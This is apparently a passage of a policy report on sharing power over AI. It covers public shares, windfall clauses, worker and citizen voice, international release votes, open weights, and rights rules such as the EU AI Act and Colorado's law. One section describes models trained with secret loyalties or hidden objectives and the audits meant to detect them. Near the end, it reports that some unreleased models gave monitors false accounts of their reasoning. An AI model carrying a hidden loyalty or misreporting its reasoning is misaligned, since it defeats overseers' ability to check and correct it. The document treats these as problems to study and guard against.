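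Sen. Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in shares. The tax would apply to AI companies with annual sales above $200 million, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). A seven-member commission would hold and vote the shares. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list drawn up by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Sanders estimates that paying out 5% of the fund each year would give everyone in America more than $1,000.

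A 5% stake in a company worth $1.75 trillion would be worth $87.5 billion. At a 5% annual return, it would earn $4.4 billion a year, or about $13 for each of roughly 342 million US residents. The table compares this with larger stakes, and with stakes in all the companies the bill would cover. Those companies would have to be worth $14 trillion in total for a 50% stake in them to equal Sanders's $7 trillion.

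| Public stake | Value | Yearly income at 5% | Yearly payment per resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of one company | $87.5 billion | $4.4 billion | $13 |
| 50% of one company | $875 billion | $43.8 billion | $128 |
| 5% of all the companies | $700 billion | $35 billion | $102 |
| 50% of all the companies | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,023 |

None of these payments, including the residents' $13, would by itself give the public a say in what the company does. If the 5% stake carried no votes, the same executives would decide when to release a model, which government to sell it to and whether to keep it for themselves. Even if the stake carried votes, the other shareholders could outvote it, and some founders hold special shares that give them a majority of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg has about 61% of the votes at Meta with less than 15% of its shares.

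Two deals from 2025 show that the government's control over a company can have little to do with the size of its stake. The US government took almost 10% of the chipmaker Intel but got no board seat, and it promised to vote with the board on most matters. At US Steel, a single "golden share" gave it almost no income but let it veto moving the headquarters or closing plants. When the company planned to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois that September, officials threatened to use the veto and the company backed down. Congress could create a similar veto over the release of dangerous models without buying half of any company. But Trump personally holds the US Steel veto while he is president, so that deal moved power to one person.

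A fund may also have to choose between income and control. Many fast-growing companies pay little or no dividend, so the fund might have to sell shares to pay residents. If it sold 5% of its shares each year, it would have about 60% left after ten years. A 50% stake would have shrunk to about 30%, and private shareholders could outvote the public.

Governments that receive money from AI companies may become less willing to slow them. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that the companies may want a public stake partly as insurance against regulation. Sanders sees the stake as a way for the public to slow AI, and with half the votes his commission could block decisions. But voters who expected $1,000 a year might oppose any delay that lowered that payment.

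Sen. Bernie Sanders argues that the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if their value fell. The government would lose no money it had invested, but the payments would shrink. PYMNTS's *Congress Weighs Public Stake in AI’s Potential Wealth Boom* points out that taxpayers could share in the losses under equity schemes in general, and that Congress would have to choose between voting and passive stakes.

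No American fund of this kind exists. Trump ordered a plan for a sovereign wealth fund in February 2025, but the government had not set one up by June 2026, the Columbia Gorge News reported. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured a fund for shares in AI companies, while Bessent wanted to put the shares towards Trump Accounts, a savings scheme for children, according to Fortune (2026). Sanders had no official co-sponsors. Companies or shareholders might also challenge a compulsory transfer as unconstitutional, the Congressional Research Service warns.

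Other governments already own parts of AI companies. Chinese state funds have invested for more than a decade, often in return for a say in decisions. Britain launched a £500 million fund for AI start-ups in 2026. The Congressional Research Service presents the fund as a way for Britain to depend less on foreign AI, so its main purpose is not to pay citizens.

Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from a public fund since 1982, longer than anywhere else. The money comes mostly from investments bought with oil revenue. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the payments did not reduce overall employment. But the income is not very secure, because politicians can cut it. In 2016 the governor reduced the dividend by about half, and the state's supreme court ruled that residents had no automatic right to the full amount.

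### Promises to share a windfall

A company can also promise to give away part of any enormous profit. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", a binding contract that a company would sign before anyone knew who would win the race to build advanced AI. In their example, the company gives nothing until its yearly profit reaches 0.1% of world output. It then gives 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, 20% of profits between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above 10%.

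World output is roughly $120 trillion. A company with $300 billion in annual profit would owe 1% of the profit above $120 billion (0.1% of world output). That is $1.8 billion, or about 22 cents for each person in the world. The clause is meant for much larger profits. A company with $6 trillion in annual profit would owe about $970 billion, or nearly $120 a person.

No leading AI company is known to have signed such a clause. OpenAI adopted something similar in 2019, when it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money and assigned the rest to its non-profit parent. It removed the cap in October 2025, when it needed to raise more money, and the non-profit received about 26% of the shares instead. A promise to share a windfall is easy to make while the windfall is hypothetical, but the company has the most reason to escape the promise when it becomes valuable. A contract that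 outsiders could enforce in court would be harder to drop.

### Seats for workers and citizens

Since 1976, German law has given employees half the seats on the supervisory boards of companies with more than 2,000 staff. Shareholders can choose the chair, who breaks ties. Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining studied a weaker rule that gives workers a third of the seats at smaller companies. A 1994 reform had exempted new companies from this rule, so the researchers could compare otherwise similar firms with and without worker seats. Worker seats did not raise wages, but companies with them invested more in equipment and buildings.

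This suggests that worker directors do little harm to a business, but that a minority of seats changes few decisions. At an AI company, worker directors would at least learn about dangerous internal models and could warn regulators if the law protected them. Congress could require AI companies to have worker directors, as Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed for large companies in 2018. But AI staff often own shares, so their interests may be closer to those of investors than to those of people whose jobs AI threatens. Those people can already win some control through collective agreements, but only in their own workplaces.

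Citizens' assemblies bring in people with no stake in the company. Organisers choose a group by lottery to reflect the population, let it hear evidence and ask it for recommendations. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens recommended ending the country's near-total ban on abortion, and 66% of voters agreed in a 2018 referendum. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-citizen climate assembly "without filter", but his government then weakened or rejected many of them.

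In 2023, Anthropic tried a quicker version of a citizens' assembly. It asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for an AI model, then trained an experimental model on the results. The company chose the question, ran the training and decided what to do with the findings, so the participants' influence was only advisory. A legislature could give an assembly more power by requiring companies to get the assembly's consent, or at least publish a detailed response to its recommendations, before releasing a model above some level of capability. Ireland's assembly met over several weekends before it voted on abortion. If frontier models arrive every few months or faster, an assembly would need a slowdown to finish its work before the next release.

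People who produce the text and images that models learn from could also bargain as a group. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) argues that without collective bargaining, information ends up either under one party's private control or open to everyone. Trusted representatives could instead set terms for its use and withhold it from companies that refused them. That would give writers or scientists some power to refuse the use of their work, though less where models have already learned from it. In the United States, self-employed writers who set prices together may break antitrust law, so they would probably need an exemption from Congress.

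### Limits on secret command

Shares and seats matter little if one person can secretly make a powerful model work for him. He could give it orders that nobody else sees, or train it to have what researchers call a secret loyalty. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes models that would persistently pursue an attacker's interests in many situations without needing a particular signal to start. Banerjee and Aarne report that more than 60% of US federal employees use AI every day, so a compromised model could influence much government work.

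Banerjee and Aarne recommend two kinds of audit. In one, auditors give the model varied tasks and look for suspicious answers. In the other, they examine its parameters for signs of tampering. Banerjee and Aarne also want the Department of Homeland Security to set up a centre where developers and national security agencies can share information about threats. The centre could help against foreign spies, but the proposal assumes the government itself is trustworthy.

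The Foundation for American Innovation points out that the executive branch evaluates AI models even though it has the means and motive to give them secret loyalties. It wants an evaluator outside the executive, so that government AI is loyal to the law rather than to an official. Congress could create one now, or give the job to the Government Accountability Office, which already audits federal agencies for Congress. *The Digital Gorilla* also recommends independent oversight bodies with the power to demand documents and testimony.

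Experiments give these audits mixed support. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth failed; it could only question the model and had no access to its parameters or training data. An outside evaluator would therefore need much more access than an ordinary customer has. Failing to find a hidden loyalty also wouldn't prove there was none.

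Legislators could add rules for using the models. For example, they might require two people from different departments to approve any instruction that switches off safeguards, with a permanent log that auditors could read. Such rules can fail to constrain the person in charge. No US launch officer can fire a nuclear weapon alone, but the president can order a launch without anyone else's consent. To stop an AI company's chief executive or a president from commanding AI alone, the second approver must be someone they cannot dismiss.

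### Sharing AI between countries

Countries without frontier developers depend on decisions made elsewhere. The June export order cut off their access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 overnight, and Axios reported that it weakened allies' ability to defend their computer systems. Experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* worry that poorer countries will react more slowly than countries with more computing power, which would widen the economic gap between them.

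Governments can share computing power, models or decisions. India already rents AI chips to its researchers and start-ups at subsidised prices, which makes them less dependent on foreign cloud companies, though the chips still come from abroad. In February 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global fund of $3 billion to help poorer countries with AI. That is about 0.7% of what the four American companies spent on infrastructure in 2025, and contributions from rich governments would be voluntary.

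COVAX, which bought COVID-19 vaccines for poorer countries, showed how such a scheme can fail. It aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 and delivered about half as many. Rich countries had bought up early supplies, and India halted exports when its own cases rose. A promise of access to AI models or chips could fail in the same way in a crisis. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a more reliable scheme, a stock of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan for members that lose their normal supply for political reasons. An international data centre could similarly run models for countries whose access had been cut off by a foreign government.

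The 2025 proposal *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* includes a more centralised scheme, in which the United States and its allies would run a joint frontier project and give it first claim on the most advanced chips, and perhaps eventually all of them. The proposal acknowledges that this could reduce the number of frontier projects from perhaps four to one. A single project would be easy to inspect and slow down, and the allies would have more say over it than they have over private companies. But countries outside the alliance would have no say, and nobody could turn to a rival if the project abused its power.

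A treaty could instead give many countries a vote on whether to release a model. PauseAI would leave such decisions to its proposed international agency, because it thinks superintelligence is too powerful for one company or country to control. Its proposal leaves out how countries would vote and whether any would have a veto, although these rules would determine who holds the power.

If each of the UN's 193 members had one vote, 97 small countries could form a majority with less than 5% of the world's population. Weighting votes by money can instead give one rich country too much power. The United States has about 16.5% of the votes at the International Monetary Fund, and the most important decisions need 85%, so it can block them alone. If every country had a veto over a model's release, each could refuse a model it objected to, but it could also keep a safe model from everyone or demand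 payment for its consent. The European Union avoids some of these problems for most laws by requiring the support of 55% of member governments that together represent 65% of the population.

No international body can currently vote on whether an AI model is released. The United States and China would have to agree to give one that power, and either could ignore a decision it disliked. A vote would also have little effect unless developers had to hold models back until it took place, so this measure depends on an international slowdown more than any other described here.

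### Open-weight models and points of control

Publishing a model's parameters spreads control quickly because nobody needs the developer's permission to run the model. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June, its customers lost access at once, whereas a business with a downloaded model could have kept using it.

That independence makes open-weight models hard to fit into a slowdown. A government can inspect five companies, but not everyone who has a copy of a model. People can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards, or use it to speed up their own research during a waiting period. Barnett warns that releasing a catastrophically dangerous model could put AI beyond governments' control.

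Open weights also spread power less evenly than they seem to. A one-terabyte model needs at least 13 H100 chips just to hold its parameters, since each chip has 80 gigabytes of memory. At 2025 prices those chips would cost about $400,000, so most people would have to use a smaller model or rent computing power from a company. Power would pass from a few developers to thousands of businesses, universities and governments, but not directly to most households.

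*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sensibly argues that neither concentrating access to AI nor spreading it widely is automatically safe. Safety depends on whether people can challenge and correct decisions. Society can probably cope with the misuse of a weak model, so publishing one leaves room for correction. That room disappears if the published model can break into most computer networks. The case for keeping such a model behind a few points of control is therefore stronger, provided that courts, auditors and outside users can check whoever holds it.

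One compromise is to delay open publication. A developer could first release a model as a paid service, then publish its parameters a year later if tests and actual use had shown that defenders could cope. The public would stay a year behind, but a slowdown would make this easier to accept, because at half the usual speed a year's lag amounts to only six months of normal progress. A slowdown would also give defenders longer to prepare for each new ability.

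### What could start now

Few of these measures strictly need a slowdown. Several existing schemes could grow with new funding or laws, but some of the most ambitious proposals need more time between models or a power to delay their release.

| Instrument | What exists | What is only proposed | Whether it needs a slowdown first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on official discretion | Court review of some orders | Mandatory disclosure; override by Congress | No |
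| Competition law | Data-sharing order against Google | Sanders's separation of AI businesses | No, but court cases may be too slow without one |
| Public computing power and models | US pilot; Apertus | CalCompute | Not for small schemes; probably for a frontier model |
| Public shares and dividends | Intel stake; British fund; Alaska's dividend | Sanders's fund; OpenAI's wealth fund | No |
| Windfall promises | No leading company known to have signed | Windfall clause | No |
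| Seats for workers | German company boards | Similar law for US companies | No |
| Citizens' assemblies | Advisory assemblies | Consent before release | Yes, if their decision is to come before release |
| Checks for secret loyalties | Research audits | Evaluator outside the executive | No |
| International votes on release | None | Agency like PauseAI's | Yes |

Limits on official discretion and checks for secret loyalties have the strongest case for being adopted first. They would be useful even if nobody slowed AI, and without them, whoever holds office could abuse a new power to slow it. They also cost little compared with a national computing programme or a $7 trillion fund.

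Rules on ownership are less urgent in one sense, because Congress can tax an AI company's shares next year as well as this year. But the companies may become harder to tax as they grow richer and governments depend on them more. Congress could pass a law early that takes effect only if the companies' profits or share of the economy reach a set level. As with a windfall clause, Congress would be asking companies to accept the terms before any company knew how much it stood to lose.

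## Rules that protect people's rights

Rules on ownership and access determine who runs AI, but a publicly owned system can still accuse an innocent person of fraud. Rules on rights protect people in that position, typically by requiring organisations to assess a system's potential harms before using it, tell the people affected, have a human review the results, and hear appeals.

These duties slow adoption in two ways. A welfare office must assess a fraud-detection system and train reviewers before switching it on. Human review then limits how widely the office can use the system. Twenty reviewers who each work 1,600 hours a year and spend two hours on a case can handle 16,000 cases. If the system flags 48,000 people a year, the office must hire 40 more reviewers or flag fewer people.

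Unlike a moratorium, such a rule can stay in force permanently, and it delays only organisations that are not ready. But it gains little time if an organisation can complete the paperwork in an afternoon.

### Accusations before safeguards

Between about 2005 and 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of cheating on childcare benefit. It often responded to a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution by demanding back everything the family had received. By 2025 almost 70,000 parents had applied for redress, and the government had accepted roughly 40,000 of them as victims.

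AI contributed to the harm in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal but did not cause most of it by itself. From 2013 the tax authority gave applications a risk score using a self-learning model that treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. Officials checked the applications with the highest scores, but Amnesty International found that the officials got no explanation for the scores. Other families came under suspicion because investigators had targeted their childminding agency. The ruinous debts resulted from officials' harsh interpretation of the benefits law, which the highest administrative court upheld until October 2019. Parents could appeal throughout, but many lost.

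The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. It promised each victim at least €30,000 and cancelled many of their debts. The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its use of nationality data and €3.7 million over a separate fraud blacklist. An impact assessment in 2013 might have caught the use of nationality, but officials would still have demanded everything back unless they and the courts had applied the benefits law differently.

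Australia's Robodebt scheme did similar damage without any AI. From 2015 to 2019, a government program spread people's yearly earnings evenly across fortnights and compared the result with the income they had reported for each one. A student who earned A$13,000 in the first half of the year and claimed benefits in the second would appear to have earned A$500 every fortnight, including those when she had no work. The government then told her to repay benefits or prove she did not owe the money.

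The scheme raised about A$1.7 billion in unlawful debts against more than 430,000 people. A 2021 settlement covered refunds, cancelled debts and A$112 million in compensation, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. The EU's AI Act would probably not cover a scheme like this, because its definition of AI leaves out software that only follows rules written by people. A law that covers only AI could even encourage agencies to choose cruder software to avoid its requirements.

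### What the AI Act bans and requires

The AI Act bans a few uses outright. Since February 2025, companies and governments may not use AI for social scoring, for predicting that someone will commit a crime from a personality profile alone, or for reading emotions at work or school, except for medical or safety reasons. They may not build facial recognition databases by collecting pictures indiscriminately from the internet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added bans on AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. These bans took effect on 2 December 2026. They cover a general-purpose image generator only if such images are a foreseeable result and its developer lacks reasonable safeguards.

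The Act sets conditions on a longer list of "high-risk" uses, including hiring, school admissions, credit scoring, public benefits, policing, migration and the courts. Developers must manage risks, check training data for bias, and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Organisations that use the systems must assign trained staff to that oversight and tell people when a system helps make decisions about them. Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before using such a system on those workers, and public authorities must register their use, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*.

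Public bodies and private providers of public services must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. Companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance must do the same. Most private employers do not have to carry one out, even for software that ranks job applicants.

### Assessing a welfare fraud detector

Consider an agency that pays housing benefit to a million households, 1% of which commit fraud. It wants to buy a model that flags 80% of the fraudsters but also 4% of honest households. The model would count as high-risk, since the agency would use it to reduce or reclaim benefits. Before using it, the agency would have to write an assessment with the six parts listed in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*:

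1. **How the agency will use the system.** The model scores every household, an investigator opens the cases with high scores, and a second official decides whether to stop payment.
2. **How long and how often.** The agency plans to run the model once a year for three years. If its errors were independent from year to year, it would wrongly flag about 11.5% of honest households at least once.
3. **Who is likely to be affected.** This includes every claimant, but especially people whose records look unusual, such as migrants, separated parents and workers with irregular pay.
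4. **What harm they face.** Each run flags 8,000 fraudsters and 39,600 honest households, so 83% of the accusations are false. The agency should also compare error rates between groups. If the model wrongly flags 8% of honest migrants and 3% of other honest claimants, it may be discriminating.
5. **How people will oversee it.** At two hours a case, the agency needs about 60 reviewers. They need to know why the model flagged a household and have the authority to overrule it.
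6. **What happens when it goes wrong.** The agency could keep paying each household until a reviewer has heard its side, open a complaints office, and set an error rate at which it will switch the model off.

The agency then sends the results to a national regulator, using a questionnaire template that the EU's AI Office must write. The agency has to update the assessment if the facts change. In similar cases it may reuse an earlier assessment or rely on one by the developer. Since the Omnibus, it can also copy in relevant parts of the privacy assessment that EU data protection law already requires.

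The main weakness is that nobody has to approve the assessment. Article 27 sets no limit on acceptable harm, so the agency could report 39,600 false accusations a year and go ahead. The agency doesn't have to consult claimants, who might know how the records go wrong. The Act's list of duties that carry its standard fines also leaves out Article 27, so each country decides the penalty for skipping the assessment. *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments* (Lasek-Markey and Hogan, 2025, *European Journal of Law and Technology*) adds that AI can threaten rights beyond the 23 that the Act identifies.

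An assessment can still change a decision. The calculation in part four would give a minister a good reason to reject the model, and a journalist or a court could ask for the document later. The assessment would slow adoption much more if a regulator had to approve it before the agency could proceed.

### Explanation, review and appeal

*Article 86* of the EU AI Act, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, gives people a right to a clear explanation of a decision that significantly harms them, such as the loss of a benefit, if a high-risk AI system contributed to it. The explanation must cover the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, points out that data protection law often does, so Article 86 mainly helps when a person made the final decision with AI's help.

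It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. Its start date was 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, and the Omnibus did not change it. But the Omnibus postponed the article that defines high-risk systems, so an agency could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027.

An explanation does not reverse a decision, but data protection law lets Europeans contest a significant decision made by a computer alone and have a person reconsider it. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. Companies therefore cannot avoid the rule simply by having an employee follow the score.

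Human review works only if reviewers can and will disagree with the machine. In 2022, the legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot do what those policies expect of them. They tend to defer to the computer, or overrule it in the wrong cases. An agency could test its reviewers by mixing in cases with known errors and counting how many they catch, because even a long review gives no protection if it misses the errors.

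### A treaty with one ratification

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened the first binding treaty on AI and human rights for signature in September 2024. Governments that join must make sure people can get enough information about significant AI systems to contest decisions based on them, and can complain to an authority. They must also assess risks to human rights and consider whether certain uses call for a moratorium or a ban.

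The Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories to the treaty, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, but only one ratification, by the EU in May 2026. According to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, the treaty takes effect three to four months after the fifth ratification, and at least three of the five must be by members of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member of the Council, so three member states and one other signatory still have to ratify. Even if they all did so in December 2026, the treaty could not take effect before April 2027.

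The treaty does not cover national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect national security. Research on systems not yet in use is also mostly exempt, so the treaty would do little to slow the development of a frontier model. Governments must apply the treaty to their own agencies but can choose how to deal with private companies. Norway promised to apply the main duties to companies directly, while Ukraine said it would take other measures. The EU said it would rely on the AI Act, so for European companies the treaty depends on duties that the EU has just postponed. The treaty provides for no fines, and governments would mainly report to one another.

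The United Nations has no treaty on AI, but its main human rights treaties already protect privacy, equality and fair hearings. In March 2024 the General Assembly agreed without a vote that governments should not use AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law. Neither that resolution nor the UN human rights chief's 2021 call for a moratorium on risky systems is legally binding.

UN work has had more effect through national courts. In 2019 Philip Alston, then the UN's expert on extreme poverty, submitted an opinion to a court in The Hague about SyRI, a Dutch system that combined government data to find people likely to commit benefit fraud. In February 2020 the court ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to privacy, and the government stopped using the system. The judges relied on the European Convention on Human Rights, signed in 1950, and did not need a law on AI.

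### Europe postpones its duties

The AI Act's high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. Less than two weeks before that date, the EU published the Omnibus, which postponed them.

| Rule | Original start | Start as of December 2026 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for uses such as hiring and benefits | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| EU duties for AI in products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |
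| EU duty to mark AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 4 months |
| Colorado's AI law | 1 February 2026 | 1 January 2027, after a rewrite | 11 months |

The European Union says it delayed the duties because the technical standards companies needed were late and many countries had not set up their regulators in time. Applying the duties anyway would have made compliance much more expensive, and more than 45 European companies, including Airbus and Siemens, had already complained about the cost. But changing the dates also has costs. In PYMNTS's *EU Slows AI Act Rollout While Industry Calls for Clarity Over Leniency*, the investor Kid Parchariyanon said start-ups needed clarity more than leniency, because uncertainty is expensive.

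In July 2025 a Commission spokesman had promised that there would be "no pause". The campaign groups AlgorithmWatch and EDRi responded to the change of course by saying that the delays were foreseeable and avoidable, and that postponement would leave people unprotected. Anticoruptie.md's *The Wrong Pause* (2025), an opinion article, argued that if Europe wanted to pause anything, it should pause the deployment of more powerful AI rather than the rules.

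The missing standards are a good reason to postpone some duties, because a developer cannot easily prove that a system is accurate enough if nobody has agreed how to measure accuracy. But the Omnibus also postponed duties that barely depend on standards, such as telling workers about a system or writing down whom it might harm. The EU could have kept the original date for those.

The European Commission first proposed that the duties for high-risk AI systems start once standards and other support were ready, or on a final date if they were not. The Commission's *AI Omnibus* (2025), a presentation to national officials, said the old timetable had not matched the time preparation took. Parliament and the member states rejected the readiness condition and chose fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Fixed dates are easier to plan for, but legislators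 have already moved them once and could move them again.

The delay also gives companies a reason to deploy sooner. A system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until somebody significantly changes its design. If a developer sells one copy of a hiring program in November 2027, it can keep selling identical copies without meeting the duties. Public authorities must bring their existing systems into line by August 2030, but our imaginary benefits agency could still run its model for more than two and a half years before it had to comply.

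Europe could have removed this reason to deploy early by barring new high-risk uses until the duties applied, much as Virginia barred police facial recognition until a statute allowed it. Late standards would then have delayed new systems rather than people's protections. But hospitals and schools would also have had to wait for useful systems, so a halt on every listed use would have been hard to defend.

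### Colorado rewrites its law

In May 2024 Colorado became the first US state to pass a broad law on the use of AI in important decisions. It required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and to assess their systems' impact every year. Governor Jared Polis signed it despite reservations. Legislators moved the start date from February 2026 to 30 June 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that on 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement while it considered a challenge to the law.

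Legislators introduced a replacement four days later, and Polis signed it on 14 May. The new law drops the duty of care and the impact assessments. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), from 1 January 2027 organisations must tell people when they use automated technology in decisions about jobs, housing, credit, insurance, education, health care or public benefits. Anyone who gets a bad result must receive a plain explanation of the technology's role within 30 days, and can correct wrong data and ask for meaningful human review.

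The new law therefore helps people mainly after a decision has gone against them. A company no longer has to look for discrimination in advance, so it can start using a system sooner. But the law covers any computation on personal data that materially influences a decision, a definition broad enough to include a program as simple as Robodebt.

The two sides still disagree about timing and strictness. In October Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce objected that the state's attorney general would finish the detailed rules only shortly before they applied. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked the state to wait at least 12 months after publishing the rules before applying them, or to phase in the duties, starting with human review. The attorney general had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and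 intentional violations" at first. The privacy group EPIC and two consumer organisations asked for stronger rules.

Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day but apply to fewer systems. They cover larger businesses, and only when a computer substantially replaces human judgement. A company can avoid them by having an employee who understands the output, considers other evidence and has the power to change the decision. This gives companies a reason to keep a competent person involved, because otherwise they must generally let people opt out of the automated process or appeal to a human. A federal law that overrode state rules could cancel the protections in both states.

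### Who can enforce these rights

A person who suspects a breach of the AI Act can complain to a national regulator. Equality bodies and other rights authorities can obtain the documents they need, though under the amended Act they request them through that regulator. The EU's AI Office handles systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI in the largest online platforms. It can inspect offices, demand access to systems and fine companies. When a national regulator refers a case, the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will act, which is probably too late for a rejected tenant who needs a flat sooner.

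| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Who enforces it | Strongest sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act bans | In force | National regulators and the AI Office | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| AI Act high-risk duties | Start in December 2027 and August 2028 | National regulators and the AI Office | €15 million or 3% of turnover for most duties |
| EU data protection law | In force since 2018 | Data protection authorities and courts | €20 million or 4% of turnover; orders to stop |
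| Council of Europe treaty | Not in force | Each government | None in the treaty |
| Colorado's law | Starts on 1 January 2027 | State attorney general | $20,000 per violation |
| California's rules | Start on 1 January 2027 | State privacy agency and attorney general | Fines per violation |

For large companies, each EU limit is the higher of the two amounts. Each EU country decides whether its regulators can fine public bodies, so the agency in the housing example might face no fine.

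Only the attorney general can enforce Colorado's new AI law, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a problem before suing. This gives companies time to correct honest mistakes, but it also lets a company wait until it is caught before it complies. The law gives individuals no new right to sue, though they can still sue under older discrimination laws. In May 2025, a federal judge in California let a job applicant, Derek Mobley, invite other applicants aged 40 and over to join his claim that Workday's screening software discriminated by age.

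Older laws have also produced most of the results in Europe, including the SyRI judgment, the Dutch fines and Italy's order against ChatGPT. Regulators and judges could use these laws without waiting for the AI Act, but they usually did so after the harm was done, and only when somebody had discovered how a system worked.

### Security, policing and migration

People have the least protection in military, defence and national security uses of AI, where the state has the most power over them. The AI Act does not apply to systems used only for these purposes. A government may therefore avoid the Act by calling a surveillance system a national security tool, although courts can still apply human rights law.

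The Act covers policing, but with exceptions. Police may use live facial recognition in public to look for certain victims, prevent an imminent terrorist attack or find suspects in serious crimes. They normally need approval from a judge or an independent authority. Police and migration agencies register their high-risk systems in a non-public part of the EU database, so a lawyer may not know there is anything to challenge.

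Migrants have further reasons for concern. The ban on using AI to read emotions covers workplaces and schools but not border posts. The EU's large databases on visas, asylum and border crossings have until the end of 2030 to comply, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). An asylum seeker may also be deported before a regulator reads her complaint. Governments argue that revealing how they detect smugglers or terrorists would help those people avoid detection. That justifies keeping some details secret, but a judge or inspector with security clearance could still examine the system before an agency uses it.

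### Whether frontier models have to slow down

Most of the rights described here do not depend on slowing frontier models. The Dutch tax authority's model and Robodebt both predated ChatGPT, so pausing the training of larger models would not have helped their victims. A rule that barred officials from reclaiming money until a person had heard the family's side would have helped many of them. Notice, correction of wrong data, appeals and impact assessments work the same way whether the software is old or new. A legislature can require these protections now and use them to hold back particular systems.

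Human review depends more on the pace of AI. If cheaper models let the housing agency check claims every month instead of once a year, it would need about 720 reviewers instead of 60. A law can still require that many reviewers, but the agency would press for an exemption. Slower adoption would give it time to hire and train people. Slower development of frontier models would help only indirectly, by slowing the fall in automation costs.

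Advances in frontier AI threaten the right to an explanation more than any other right. A benefits office can list the factors in a simple risk score, but a general-purpose model can write a convincing reason that has little to do with how it reached its answer. Insiders told Axios that some unreleased models gave monitors false accounts of their reasoning. Researchers would need time to develop reliable ways to check such explanations, and new models may undo their progress. Until they succeed, legislators could bar agencies from using a model to make decisions about benefits or jobs if nobody can verify its reasons, even while companies continue to develop it.

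Privacy also depends partly on when the most capable models are released. A model that can break into hospital computers threatens patients who have never used AI and whose hospital may have followed every rule. An appeal cannot make stolen medical records secret again, so delaying the model's release until hospitals have repaired their systems protects these patients more than any right to an explanation.
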